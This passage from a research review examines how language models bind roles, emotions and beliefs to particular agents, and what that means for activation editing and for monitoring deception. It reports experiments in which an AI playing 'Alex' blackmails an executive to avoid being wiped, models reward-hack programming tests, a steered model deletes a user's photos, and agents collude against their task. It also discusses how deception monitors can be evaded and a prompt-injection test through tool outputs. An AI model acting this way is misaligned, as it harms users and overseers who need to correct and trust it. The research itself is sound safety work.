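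A trained model isn't linear, so it could in principle give a positive score. If its roles were all or nothing, a strong enough push would make the doctor the agent in every sentence and close the gap. But pushes of the size used here seem to stay in the nearly linear range. On Gemma-3-27B-IT, doubling c roughly doubled the average shift in the answers, from 0.328 to 0.645 to 1.255. The binding score grew by factors of 4.2 and 3.2, close to the factor of 4 that the curvature formula predicts. Pushes along J-lens vectors behave similarly in other models. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compared the changes in other words' log-probabilities with a first-order prediction across 19 language models. The average rank correlation was 0.70, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 when the words were shuffled.

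We should therefore expect a score near zero from these pushes whether or not they changed the binding. The experiment asked only about the agent. Asking about the patient as well would be a more direct test, and it needs no assumption about curvature. If the push only favours the word "doctor", the model should become more likely to answer "doctor" both when asked who treated someone and when asked whom someone treated. If the push puts the doctor in the agent role and the lawyer in the patient role, the second answer should move towards "lawyer".

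### One token at one layer

The researchers also checked their editing method by swapping the J-lens coordinates of two words, such as "doctor" and "nurse", much as Gurnee and colleagues had done in Claude, and measuring how much more likely the second word became. The check failed on all three models because the probability rose by less than 0.005 on each, and they had required a rise of at least 0.05. Dawlah and colleagues acknowledge that the results of the pushes could therefore mean either that the direction is irrelevant to binding or that the edit is too weak to affect it.

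The swaps probably failed in part because the edits covered only one layer, whereas the successful swaps in Claude mostly covered a band of layers. That layer may also be too late, since an edit three quarters of the way through the model can't affect anything that attention has already copied from the target's token. In Gemma-2-2b, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the signals on a list's tokens had their effect by layer 19 of 26, slightly before that depth. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because the pushes did shift the answers on both Gemma models.

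Successful role edits have covered more tokens and layers. McCoy and colleagues edited many tokens in many layers of GPT-OSS, and Feng and Steinhardt's tag swaps changed both entities at every layer. So the failure of a push on one token at one layer doesn't show that additive edits in general can't change roles.

Dawlah and colleagues suggest that future work use a better control, patching in the activation from the role-reversed sentence at the same token and layer. If the patch doesn't reverse the answer, no vector added there could be expected to. If it does, the size of its effect is a target for pushing along the role direction.

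### Removing the J-space instead

In the last experiment, the researchers removed the part of the activation at the same layer that lies along its ten most active J-lens vectors, or along ten random directions as a control. They compared the effect on a role task (naming the agent) and a recall task (recalling which of the two people matched a professional cue). The "deficit" is the share of the log-odds margin lost on the role task minus the share lost on the recall task. For example, if the role margin falls from 10 to 6 (40%) and the recall margin from 8 to 7 (12.5%), the deficit is 0.275.

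These are the results at the target's token:

| Model | Role accuracy before | Role accuracy after | Deficit | Deficit, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.790 | 0.768 | 0.014 | −0.009 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.883 | 0.736 | 0.273 | 0.101 |
| Gemma-3-27B-IT | 0.990 | 0.740 | 0.275 | 0.006 |

At the end of the sentence, the deficit was 0.008 or less on every model.

The result for Gemma-3-27B-IT is clear. Removing random directions changed the activation nearly as much as removing the J-lens vectors but did almost no harm, and the model still answered 92% of the recall questions correctly. The negative result for Qwen at this layer is fairly convincing, since removing the J-lens vectors changed its activations about five times as much as removing random directions and still did little damage.

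Gemma-3-12B's deficit is almost as large, but Dawlah and colleagues set it aside under a rule fixed in advance, because the role and recall tasks weren't equally difficult for the model before the edit. Recall also suffered, and removing random directions produced a sizeable deficit too. These problems make the result inconclusive, although the study groups Gemma with Qwen as showing no damage specific to binding.

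The ablation result is also hard to reconcile with the probe results. On Gemma-3-27B-IT, a probe reading the J-space at the target's token scored 0.510 on a new pair of people, no better than guessing. Yet removing the most active J-lens vectors at that token reduced the model's role accuracy by a quarter. The J-space may hold roles there in a form specific to each pair. Or it may hold no roles, but later layers need something in it to find or use the role stored elsewhere.

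It is unknown why Gemma-3-27B-IT differs from the other two models. Dawlah and colleagues describe it as the only instruction-tuned model of the three and say they can't separate the effects of instruction tuning and size. But the Hugging Face model card for *Qwen3.6-27B* lists both pre-training and post-training, so it isn't a base model. If they ran that version, a post-trained model of the same size showed no damage, and neither size nor post-training in general is enough to explain the difference. The architectures also differ, since three quarters of Qwen's layers use a form of linear attention.

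### The R-lens

Dawlah and colleagues repeated the ablation on Gemma-3-27B-IT with the R-lens (Blank, Bhatia and Nanda, *R-lens*, 2026) to check that the result didn't depend on how the J-lens is computed. The deficit was 0.280 with the R-lens and 0.299 with a J-lens fitted to the same texts.

The R-lens is constructed like the J-lens, except in how it computes the average Jacobian. This computation carries derivatives backwards from the final layer, and errors build up on the way. Blank, Bhatia and Nanda leave the model's forward pass unchanged but replace some of the derivatives with rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for tracing an output back to the inputs responsible for it. One rule treats the scaling factor in normalisation as a constant, and another does the same for the nonlinear factor in the MLP's activation function. Where an MLP multiplies two branches together,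 a third rule divides the credit evenly between them.

The R-lens improves on the J-lens mainly in early layers. Given "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens reading at "sushi" includes "Japan" from layer 2, while the J-lens reading includes it only from layer 14. The smallest models the developers tested did not show this advantage. In nearly all the models, deleting the R-lens direction for the unstated intermediate concept reduced accuracy on 30 two-step questions more than deleting the J-lens direction did.

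The R-lens produces a ranked list of vocabulary tokens, so "doctor" has one vector per layer, whether the doctor is the agent or the patient. Dawlah and colleagues at one point describe its directions as indexed by relation instead of by word, but the developers' account doesn't support this. Agreement between the R-lens and the J-lens therefore makes an artefact of the J-lens calculation less likely, but it doesn't test a lens that can express relations. The ablations were also at layer 46 of 62, where the two lenses should differ less than they do in early layers.

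### Who plans to deceive whom

The study's practical motive is monitoring. Suppose a monitor reads an AI system's J-space while the system works and finds "model", "user", "plan" and "deceive". These concepts fit both "the model plans to deceive the user", which calls for intervention, and "the user plans to deceive the model", which may call for caution towards the user. Dawlah and colleagues conclude that such a monitor would respond similarly to both.

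Sometimes the context supplies the missing role. Gurnee and colleagues found "secretly" and "trick" in the J-space of a model trained to write malicious code, at the start of its responses. If the user has only asked an ordinary programming question, only the model could plausibly be doing the tricking. But when an assistant sorts a user's email and some of the messages are scams, "trick" may be active because the assistant has recognised the fraud, so a monitor that flagged the word would raise many false alarms. Gurnee and colleagues regard the J-lens as useful for monitoring but not sufficient. They add that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might bypass the J-space, and that a plan's key concept might not have a single-token name.

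The decoding results support this worry more directly than the pushes do, because a monitor reads activations and doesn't edit them. They also suggest a remedy. A monitor for deception usually has to distinguish the same two parties, the model and the user, so it may not need a direction for "agent" that transfers to doctors and drivers. Researchers could train a probe on the full activations for that one pair, the condition in which accuracy was 0.975 or higher. However, these results come from short sentences that a model has read, which are very different from a plan that the model has formed, and Dawlah and colleagues leave realistic monitoring as an open question.

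Another approach avoids the binding problem by fixing the role in advance. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts to detect when an assistant says something it believes is false. One test used two models that both deny having the same hidden goal, but only one of them is lying. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts are structurally identical. A probe that attends across many tokens and layers flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the true denials. The text alone couldn't have separated them, so full activations evidently contain information that a monitor can use. But this doesn't require the probe to identify who is deceiving whom, because it only classifies the assistant's statements.

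A free-text description of an activation could specify who did what. Gurnee and colleagues note that methods that produce such descriptions can express relationships the J-lens cannot, but they require far more resources and are more likely to invent content that the activation doesn't contain. In monitoring, an invented role could be worse than a missing one, because "the model plans to deceive the user" would look like a finding even if the description had reversed the two parties.

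## Emotion directions for the speaker and for the other party

In a conversation, the text marks whose turn it is, which gives a model a simple way to distinguish the two parties. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other party's. They also showed that adding emotion vectors can make the model much more likely to blackmail someone or cheat. But those experiments used general emotion vectors, so they don't show that an edit can change the assistant's emotion without changing anyone else's.

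### Emotion vectors from stories

Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotions, a total of 205,200. It was told not to use the emotion word or its synonyms, so each story had to convey the emotion through behaviour, speech and circumstances. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations about two thirds of the way through the model, over every token from the 50th onwards, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues.

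This recipe averages over thousands of characters, so the vector for "desperate" carries no information about who is desperate. The same vectors worked for different people. At strength 0.5, they raised the probability of the matching emotion word both after "He feels" and after "I feel". (Strengths here are fractions of the average length of an activation.)

The arrangement of the vectors resembles human judgements of emotion, with a main axis that runs from unpleasant to pleasant and has a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations of up to 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller open models. However, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) reports that much of this geometry is already present in Gemma-2-27B's token embeddings, before any layer has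 processed the context. The geometry is therefore little help in finding out how a model assigns emotions to people.

### The emotion at one point in the text

Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that the vectors mark the emotion relevant to the current and upcoming words, and don't follow one character through the text. They wrote eight messages in which the user's emotion differed from the one expected in the reply, such as one from a user who is nervous about AI. Across these messages, the vectors' readings at the end of the user's turn had a correlation of only 0.11 with those at the colon after "Assistant". The readings at the colon predicted those in the reply better than the readings at the end of the user's turn did (0.87 against 0.59).

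Another test used 16 texts in which one person feels one emotion and a second person feels another. When a later sentence referred back to one of them, that person's emotion became active again in the later layers, while the other person's emotion stayed low. The model evidently binds emotions to people, but it retrieves them when they become relevant, much as it looks up Alice's city.

The researchers also looked for a persistent record of a character's emotion. They trained a classifier on dialogues that included characters who hid their emotion or talked about something else. It chose the right emotion out of 15 in 39–83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% by chance. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. A persistent record might still exist in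 a non-linear form, or in the keys and values that attention reads.

An experimenter who wants to calm the assistant may therefore have no single stored emotional state to overwrite, and would have to apply the edit at each token where the emotion matters.

### Directions that depend on whose turn it is

To separate the two parties' emotions, Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI assistant and chose each speaker's emotion independently at random. Averaging over all dialogues with an angry human therefore largely cancels the assistant's emotion. The researchers computed four sets of vectors, one for each party's emotion on each party's tokens.

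The directions for the human's emotion on the human's tokens were nearly the same as those for the assistant's emotion on the assistant's tokens. These are the present-speaker directions. The directions for each party's emotion on the other party's tokens also matched each other, and these are the other-speaker directions. Present-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly perpendicular. If the model had one direction for "the user is angry" and another for "the assistant is angry", the two sets for each party would have resembled each other. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names gave the same pattern, so the directions depend on whose turn it is and not on who the parties are.

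A vector alone therefore doesn't determine whose emotion an edit should change. The tokens matter as well:

| Vector added | At the user's tokens | At the assistant's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| "The present speaker is calm" | User becomes calm | Assistant becomes calm |
| "The other speaker is calm" | Assistant becomes calm | User becomes calm |

Adding either vector throughout the conversation should affect both parties. The general vectors from the stories are closer to the present-speaker set, so their effects should mostly match those in the first row.

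The two sets of emotion vectors resemble the current-entity and prior-entity slots in Qwen3-32B. However, the slots had rather different patterns of similarity between traits, whereas the patterns for the two emotion sets are very similar. This could help editing, because a rotation might turn present-speaker vectors into other-speaker vectors, even for emotions that the experimenter has no dialogues for. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't test such a rotation.

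The sets are not fully independent, though. The vector for "the other speaker is angry" overlaps by 0.36 with "the present speaker is sorry" and by 0.34 with "the present speaker is guilty". By the spillover formula, an edit of size 1 that makes the assistant less sorry also lowers the readout of the user's anger by 0.36. The overlap may reflect how the model prepares a reaction to the other party. It could also come from the dialogues, if the model that wrote them portrayed natural pairs of emotions better than odd ones.

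### Steering along each set

Sofroniew and colleagues steered the reply to "Hi, Claude." with vectors from both sets, taken from the assistant's tokens. With the present-speaker vector for "afraid", the model wrote that it needed help, while with the other-speaker vector it wrote "You're safe." With the other-speaker vector for "angry", it apologised and wrote that it understood the user was upset.

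We would expect these replies if the second vector changes the model's view of the user. But an apology could also result from the overlap with "sorry", even if that view didn't change. The evidence is qualitative, and many of the published replies are barely coherent. For instance, the other-speaker vector for "surprised" produced a welcome to a luxury car dealership. The researchers didn't report asking the steered model how the user felt.

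### Blackmail and reward hacking

The two experiments on misaligned behaviour used the general story vectors. In one, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's email. Alex learns that Kyle Johnson, the chief technology officer, will wipe Alex within minutes and is having an affair. This experiment used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the test too often. The other experiment used programming tasks in which no honest solution could pass all the tests. It measured reward hacking, which here means passing the tests without doing the task as intended.

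The table shows how often the model misbehaved in this blackmail scenario and in one of the programming tasks, which was to sum lists of numbers impossibly fast.

| Edit | Blackmail | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| "Desperate", +0.05 | 72% | 100% |
| "Calm", −0.05 | 66% | 100% |
| "Desperate", −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| "Calm", +0.05 | 0% | 0% |

Across seven programming tasks, moving the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1 raised the rate of reward hacking from about 5% to about 70%. The same change in "calm" lowered it from about 65% to about 10%. Because opposite signs had opposite effects, these results can't be explained by the edits simply disrupting the model. Stronger edits could also change the kind of misbehaviour. With "calm" at −0.1, Alex often skipped the blackmail and revealed the affair to the whole company. With "angry", blackmail peaked at a strength of 0.025,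 and at 0.1 Alex was also prone to exposing the affair in a rage.

It is less clear whose emotion the edit changed. Sofroniew and colleagues describe steering "throughout" the blackmail evaluation, without saying whether this included the prompt, and they don't specify which tokens they steered for reward hacking. The blackmail prompt contains Kyle's emails, and the "desperate" vector was already strongly active where he begs a colleague to keep his secret. If the edit covered those tokens, it probably made Kyle seem more desperate too. A desperate person is a more promising target for blackmail, so this could explain some of the rise from 22% to 72%.

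The researchers didn't report measuring how the edits changed the model's view of Kyle or the user, in either experiment or in a third on flattery. Their published transcripts contain some hints. With "angry" at +0.1, Alex called a colleague "furious", but later mocked the same colleague's email for merely expressing "concern". In the flattery test, a user was scared because their paintings seemed to predict disasters. The unsteered model acknowledged the fear and suggested a simple test. With "calm" at −0.1, it told the user that they were terrified, desperate and having a mental breakdown. These are single examples, and an agitated speaker may exaggerate other people's feelings anyway, but a spillover test should measure changes like these.

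*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the vectors may represent types of situation, which people tend to describe in emotional language, rather than anyone's emotion. It cites results from Anthropic's later model Mythos Preview, in which positive emotion vectors increased a class of destructive actions and negative ones suppressed it. *Breaking Bad* (2026) describes a vector for how badly a task is going and distinguishes it from mere desperation. On one task, adding the vector raised reward hacking from 41% to 75%, and to 87% at double the strength. If the "desperate" vector mainly represents things going badly, it describes the situation that Alex and Kyle share, and there may be no separate emotion of Alex's for it to edit.

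### The reproduction on Llama 3.1 8B

In one experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues edited only chosen tokens. The model repeatedly chose between two activities from a list of 64, and the researchers added an emotion vector at strength 0.5 only to the words describing half of the activities. They used the choices to compute an Elo rating for each activity. The "blissful" vector raised the edited activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the emotion's natural activation predicted the model's preferences.

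*Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) repeated this on Llama 3.1 8B with the same number of emotions and stories. The vectors again detected unstated emotions, ranking the intended one first in 9 of 12 scenarios, and most of them predicted preferences. But steering had the wrong sign, with a correlation of −0.962, and only 3 of 35 vectors moved the ratings in the expected direction. The effects were also tiny. Steering with "content" lowered ratings by 4.6 points, and steering with "hostile" raised them by 0.7.

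Hong attributes the reversal to Llama's safety training, suggesting that positive vectors lowered the appeal of harmful activities by more than they raised the appeal of the others. In an earlier run without the unsafe and misaligned activities, the effect had the expected sign. Hong attributes the small effects to Llama's weaker preferences, but the positive vector's effect was about 46 times smaller than in Claude, while the range of Llama's ratings was only 3.6 times narrower. The choice of layer may be part of the reason. Hong steered at a single layer, two thirds of the way through the model, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues edited a range of middle layers and found little effect outside it.

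This reproduction covers only the first part of the original study. It doesn't test the speaker directions, blackmail or reward hacking, so it isn't evidence for or against the claim that a model represents the two parties' emotions separately.

### Calming the assistant but not the user

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that a system could watch for extreme emotion activations and intervene to calm the model. Doing this with a general vector could be dangerous. When a user wrote that they were going to kill themselves that night, the "desperate" vector was intensely active on both the user's message and the assistant's reply. Subtracting it everywhere might prevent blackmail in one conversation but make the model underestimate a user's crisis in another.

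The speaker directions offer a more selective edit. At the assistant's tokens only, an experimenter could apply

h ← h + α(p_calm − p_desperate)

where p is the present-speaker vector for each emotion. The user's tokens would keep their record of the user's desperation, and the edit should barely move the other-speaker readout for the same emotion.

Two studies used general emotion vectors to test related kinds of selectivity. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) added these vectors to the tokens of face images. In one model, this changed the predicted emotion for 47% of images but the predicted gender for only 2%, so the edit was fairly specific to emotion. But comparing emotion with gender doesn't test whether an edit is also specific to one person.

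Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, added pain, sadness and fear vectors to three open models at every token, then had them classify either their own state or the tone of a neutral passage by someone else. The models named pain at most 2.2 percentage points more often for themselves than for the passage. They named sadness or fear 2 to 30 points more often for themselves in 6 of 20 comparisons, and the rest showed no such excess. At high doses, the pain vector therefore affected the models' judgements of someone else's text about as much as their reports about themselves, so an edit meant for the assistant alone may also affect its judgements of others. Self-reports are also a poor measure of whether an edit worked. The pain vector made Qwen2.5-32B choose to delete a user's photographs in at least 80% of trials, although the model never reported pain in the main experiment.

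Neither study used separate speaker directions. To test them, researchers could apply the edit above to some conversations with a desperate user and others with a calm one. They would measure the assistant's behaviour, ask the model how the user feels, and check whether its reply still suits the user's situation. The most informative control would be the other-speaker version of the edit, applied at the same strength and to the same tokens, which should change the model's view of the user instead. Even a good result might not carry over to the blackmail scenario, because Kyle is neither the user nor the assistant. His words appear inside the user's turn, and two sets of directions may not be enough to tell three parties apart.

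## Editing the beliefs and intentions of one agent among several

An edit intended for one character's emotion can affect another character. Edits to beliefs can also fail in a second way, even in a story with a single character. The model has to keep what the character thinks separate from what is true, and an edit to one can corrupt the other.

### A character and an all-knowing observer

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, made an early attempt at such edits. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor either sees the swap and has a true belief about the pitcher, or misses it and has a false one. Each story was followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and the researchers trained linear probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B.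 One probe predicted whether Noor would believe the statement, and another whether an all-knowing observer would. Probes on many heads could predict the observer's belief. For Noor's belief, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers reached over 80% accuracy.

Another probe distinguished all four combinations of the two labels, which gave a direction for "true for the character, false for the observer". The edits added such directions to the outputs of the most informative heads while the model answered questions about the character's belief. "Both" is the share of stories for which the model got both versions right.

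| Edit | Mistral: true belief | Mistral: false belief | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: true belief | DeepSeek: false belief | DeepSeek: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Random direction | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| "True for the character" | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| "False for the observer" | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
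| "True for the character, false for the observer" | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.38 |

These results don't show whether the edits that improved answers about the character's belief made answers about the observer's belief worse, because every question is about the character. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask the edited model what was really in the pitcher. There is some reason to expect that its answers would have been worse. Pushing towards the character's belief alone did not improve Mistral's answers, and both of the edits that did improve them also pushed against the observer's belief.

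The edit may also have made the models readier to treat any character as mistaken. Suppose the log-odds for "she is mistaken" are −1 when Noor misses the swap and −5 when she sees it. Adding 2 to both makes both answers correct, although the edit contains nothing about what Noor saw. Correcting a constant bias in this way could explain even Mistral's rise from 0.31 to 0.58. In DeepSeek, the gain on false beliefs came with a loss on true ones, and the share of stories with both versions right barely moved. (Some of the lost accuracy on true beliefs came from answers in an invalid format.)

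### Mental spaces

The linguist Gilles Fauconnier treated beliefs, pictures, memories and hypotheticals as "mental spaces", contexts in which the same thing can have different attributes. A flower can be red in reality and purple in a portrait. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, tested whether language models handle these contexts with one mechanism. They describe two small subspaces of the activations, a value slot that holds an attribute such as a colour and a router that selects the mental space whose value answers the question.

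To see how the space combines with the identity of the object, they fitted a sum to the activations for different objects in different spaces:

activation(cup, painting) ≈ μ + u_cup + v_painting

The sum explained 92–95% of the variation in three models with about 3 billion parameters, and its object and space parts were nearly perpendicular. This is much like the additive address in the small network that looked up facts.

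An additive geometry doesn't guarantee that an additive edit will work. The formula suggests that adding v_painting − v_reality would make the model answer with the colour in the painting. A difference-of-means vector moved Qwen2.5-3B to that colour in 48% of cases, but 20 random directions of the same length did so in 16–58%, so the edit fails the strength-matched control.

Distributed alignment search worked. It freezes the model and trains a small subspace so that replacing an activation's component in that subspace with the corresponding component from another text changes the answer as intended. Replacing one trained dimension changed 88% of answers, compared with 58% for a random dimension, and replacing four trained dimensions changed all of them. The replacement is linear but not additive, because the change it makes to the activation depends on both texts.

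Different kinds of space also share the router. A subspace trained on hypotheticals ("if things were different") also controlled beliefs, past states and paintings. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is the subspace's effect on its own kind of space, transfer averaged between 0.71 and 0.89 in the three models. This fits Fauconnier's theory, but it also means that an edit meant for beliefs may change how the model handles hypotheticals.

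Steele and colleagues also looked for a double dissociation, in which each of two edits changes a different measurement and leaves the other unchanged. They gave the model a colour and a sorting rule (blue and green objects go to Anna, red and brown ones to Ben). They trained one subspace to change the colour the model reports and another to change who gets the object.

| Subspace trained on | Qwen: colour changed | Qwen: recipient changed | Falcon3: colour changed | Falcon3: recipient changed |
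|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported colour | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Recipient | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

In Qwen, an edit could make the model report a new colour and still give the object to the person who should get the old one. The separation was less clean in Falcon3, and Pythia couldn't apply the rule for who gets the object. This test separates two uses of one fact, but it matters more for spillover whether the colour in reality and the colour in the painting can be edited through separate subspaces. That succeeded only partly, because editing either subspace shifted both colours, though it shifted its own colour more.

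### One value slot for belief and reality

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), a companion study, tests models on texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." At the token that holds the colour, a subspace trained to change answers about Anna's belief also changed answers about reality, 87–95% as strongly. A linear probe identified with perfect accuracy whether a colour came from the belief clause or the reality clause, so the token contains that information, but the model doesn't make the distinction there.

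The model chooses between the real colour and the colour Anna believes in at the end of the question. Steele and colleagues replaced a small part of the activation at that point, a subspace, with the same part from a text about somebody's belief concerning another object in another colour. A question that normally got the real colour now got Anna's colour every time, and never the colour from the other text. Replacing a separate subspace switched answers from Anna's colour to the real one. In the main tests, using either subspace to make the opposite switch achieved at most 16% of the effect. The model also relies on these subspaces in ordinary use. Removing the belief subspace from OLMo-2-7B cut its accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero.

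"Editing Anna's belief" could mean two things. One is changing the colour at its own token, which changes what she believes in the text. The choice of token binds the new colour to her, as it did with Alice's city. The other is changing the router, which redirects a single question and leaves her belief unchanged.

Neither study settles whether an edit can distinguish between two believers. The "entity" in the additive formula is the cup, not the person, and the main contrast is between one character's beliefs and reality. If Anna thinks the cup is blue and Ben thinks it is green, both colours are in belief spaces, and the model needs something more to distinguish Anna's belief from Ben's.

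### Two agents in every token

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, tested agent-specific edits in a setting where the choice of token can't help target one agent, because each token combines both agents' symbols. The agents are simple random machines. Each has a hidden state, reads the other's latest symbol, emits its own and updates its state. A four-layer transformer is trained to predict the next combined token. "Belief" here means the observer's probabilities for an agent's hidden state, not something the agent believes.

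Call the observer's estimates for the two agents b_A and b_B. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that if the estimates start out independent, the joint estimate always remains a product:

b_joint = b_A ⊗ b_B

The two lists b_A and b_B determine this whole table, so the network can store just the lists. Storing them side by side takes 5 dimensions in the main experiment, where the table would take 11. For five agents that pass messages around a ring, the lists take 40 dimensions and the table would take 59,048. The trained networks stored the lists side by side. Linear probes recovered both estimates almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992), and with more agents the number of dimensions grew about as slowly as expected for side-by-side storage.

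To edit one agent, the researchers fitted a matrix E_A that describes how the estimate of agent A appears in the activation h, then added

h ← h + E_A(b′_A − b_A)

where b′_A is the new estimate. They compared the network's next prediction with the ideal one for an observer who had changed its mind about agent A only. The edit closed about 98% of the gap. Since the prediction covers both agents' symbols, damage to the estimate of agent B would have lowered the score. This is about as close as any experiment comes to the second condition for control, and it does it with an additive edit.

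This is still a favourable case because the researchers built the agents, so they could calculate b_A exactly and compute a new vector for every sequence. They also made the edit after the last layer, where only the normalisation and the output matrix act on it, so no further reasoning had to use the new estimate. Some processes couldn't be steered this way, and inverting the probes to get the edit vectors worked poorly, apparently because probes sometimes find directions with little causal effect.

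The separation can also break down when the network sees the symbols of only one agent. A surprising symbol from Bob might mean that Bob's state has changed or that Alice sent him something unusual. The more likely one explanation is, the less likely the other becomes, so the observer can't estimate the two independently. In one set of processes, an ideal observer needs 8 dimensions when it sees both agents and about 22 when either one's symbols are hidden. The trained transformers used an average of 16 and 27 dimensions, respectively, for 95% of the variation in their activations. These experiments didn't test edits, but if the two estimates are entangled, changing one and keeping the other fixed may describe a situation that the network never represents.

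### Intentions that two agents share

In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) studied groups of four agents working on a task, all running separately on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the collusion runs, two of the agents had private instructions to work against the task together. The researchers read each agent's J-space just before it replied. Words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse were among the strongest in 86 of 100 colluding agents, and in 33 of 100 when the same agents had honest instructions. Remorse differed most, appearing in 51 agents with colluding instructions and 3 with honest ones. In 35 of 50 collusion runs, the two colluders shared such a concept that neither of the other agents had. In the honest runs, any pair of agents shared a concept in this way in 4 of 50.

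The gap is probably a little too large, because the researchers chose the words from the colluders' readings. The words also include "biased" and "wrong", which an honest agent could have in mind while reviewing a flawed product. Finding the same word in both colluders doesn't establish that they share an intention. Both had read instructions to collude, and the J-lens doesn't show who means to mislead whom.

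Causal evidence comes from another task, in which one agent had to infer from its partner's messages whether a count was low, neutral or high. Molinari and Bettineschi swapped the J-lens coordinates for low and high at every token except the last. At 1.25 times the normal strength, the agent read 57% of the low counts as high, up from 2%. Swaps of random word pairs had no such effect, so the agent uses its J-space to interpret the messages. But each agent has its own activations, so an experimenter can target one agent just by editing its run, whereas in a conversation a single run has to represent both parties.

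### An honest assistant and a dishonest customer

Suppose an assistant handles customer service for an online shop. A customer, Max, writes that his laptop never arrived. He asks for a refund and asks whether the shop's insurance covers theft. The assistant can see that Max signed for the laptop and later asked for help setting it up. It can also see that the insurance excludes theft, but it tells him that theft is covered because the shop wants to sell more policies. Max and the assistant are now both lying. We want the assistant to tell the truth about the insurance and still judge that Max's story is probably false.

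A bag of concepts can't express this goal, just as it couldn't distinguish a model that deceives its user from a user who deceives the model. Let d be a general deception vector, the difference of means between texts in which various speakers lie and texts in which they tell the truth. The experimenter can subtract it at every token or only at the assistant's. A third option is an agent-specific vector q, fitted on the assistant's tokens in dialogues where each party's honesty varies independently:

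q = mean(h, assistant lies) − mean(h, assistant is honest)

The user's honesty averages out of q, as the other party's emotion did in the speaker-specific emotion vectors.

| Edit | Assistant's honesty | Estimate of Max | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract d at all tokens | Should rise | Likely to become too trusting | Inference from edits to trust and emotion |
| Subtract d at the assistant's tokens | Should rise | Less affected, but still at risk | Honesty measured in a similar edit; the rest inferred |
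| Subtract q at the assistant's tokens | Should rise | Should stay accurate | Inference from emotion vectors and small networks |

Subtracting d at every token should weaken whatever marks Max as a liar at his own tokens. The best evidence that edits there matter comes from *TrustMI*, in which Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) trained vectors on 1,800 pairs of replies that differed in whether the assistant relied on a claim it couldn't check. Adding the vectors to the user's last message made six models rely on the user more, and subtracting them made the models rely on the user less. But a deception vector may behave differently. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) took deception vectors from a model's own responses and applied them at all tokens. Such a vector might mostly represent the model's own lying and do little at Max's tokens. Scoring how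 deceptive the replies are, as Luikham did, wouldn't reveal whether the model's view of the user had changed.

One option is to apply the edit **only at the assistant's tokens**. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) provides direct evidence for the first half of the goal. In runs that seemed likely to end in deception, adding a general honesty vector while an agent generated its output raised honest outcomes from 50.0% to 71.6%. The edit would also leave the information about Max at his own tokens unchanged. But an honest reply may have to point out that Max signed for the laptop. To do that, the assistant needs to represent at its own tokens that Max is lying, and the edit removes the idea of lying there. Lasnier and colleagues also trained trust vectors for the assistant's tokens, and these shifted reliance on the user about as well. Restricting the edit to the assistant's tokens could therefore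 still change its estimate of Max.

The vectors for the two places were nearly perpendicular, with cosine similarities between −0.06 and 0.17, so a vector that works in one place may not suit the other. In a test with malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs, subtracting the trust vector from both user messages and tool outputs cut the attacks' success rate against Qwen3.5-27B from 33.6% to 7.1%. Subtracting it from user messages alone didn't reduce the success rate in any of the six models. In Qwen3.5-9B the rate rose from 14.3% to 21.2%, possibly because a model that trusts its user less relies more on its tools. That would be a kind of spillover, in which an edit to how the model treats one party worsens its behaviour towards another source.

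**An agent-specific vector** is the most promising edit, but it has the least direct evidence. The speaker-specific emotion vectors suggest that q could be nearly separate from the direction for "the other speaker is lying", and the factored networks show that an additive edit can change one agent's estimate cleanly. These results may not carry over, because honesty isn't an emotion and Max isn't a random machine with a known state. What he did with the laptop is also mostly hidden from the model, so its estimate of him may be entangled with its estimate of the shop's records.

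### What a safety team would have to measure

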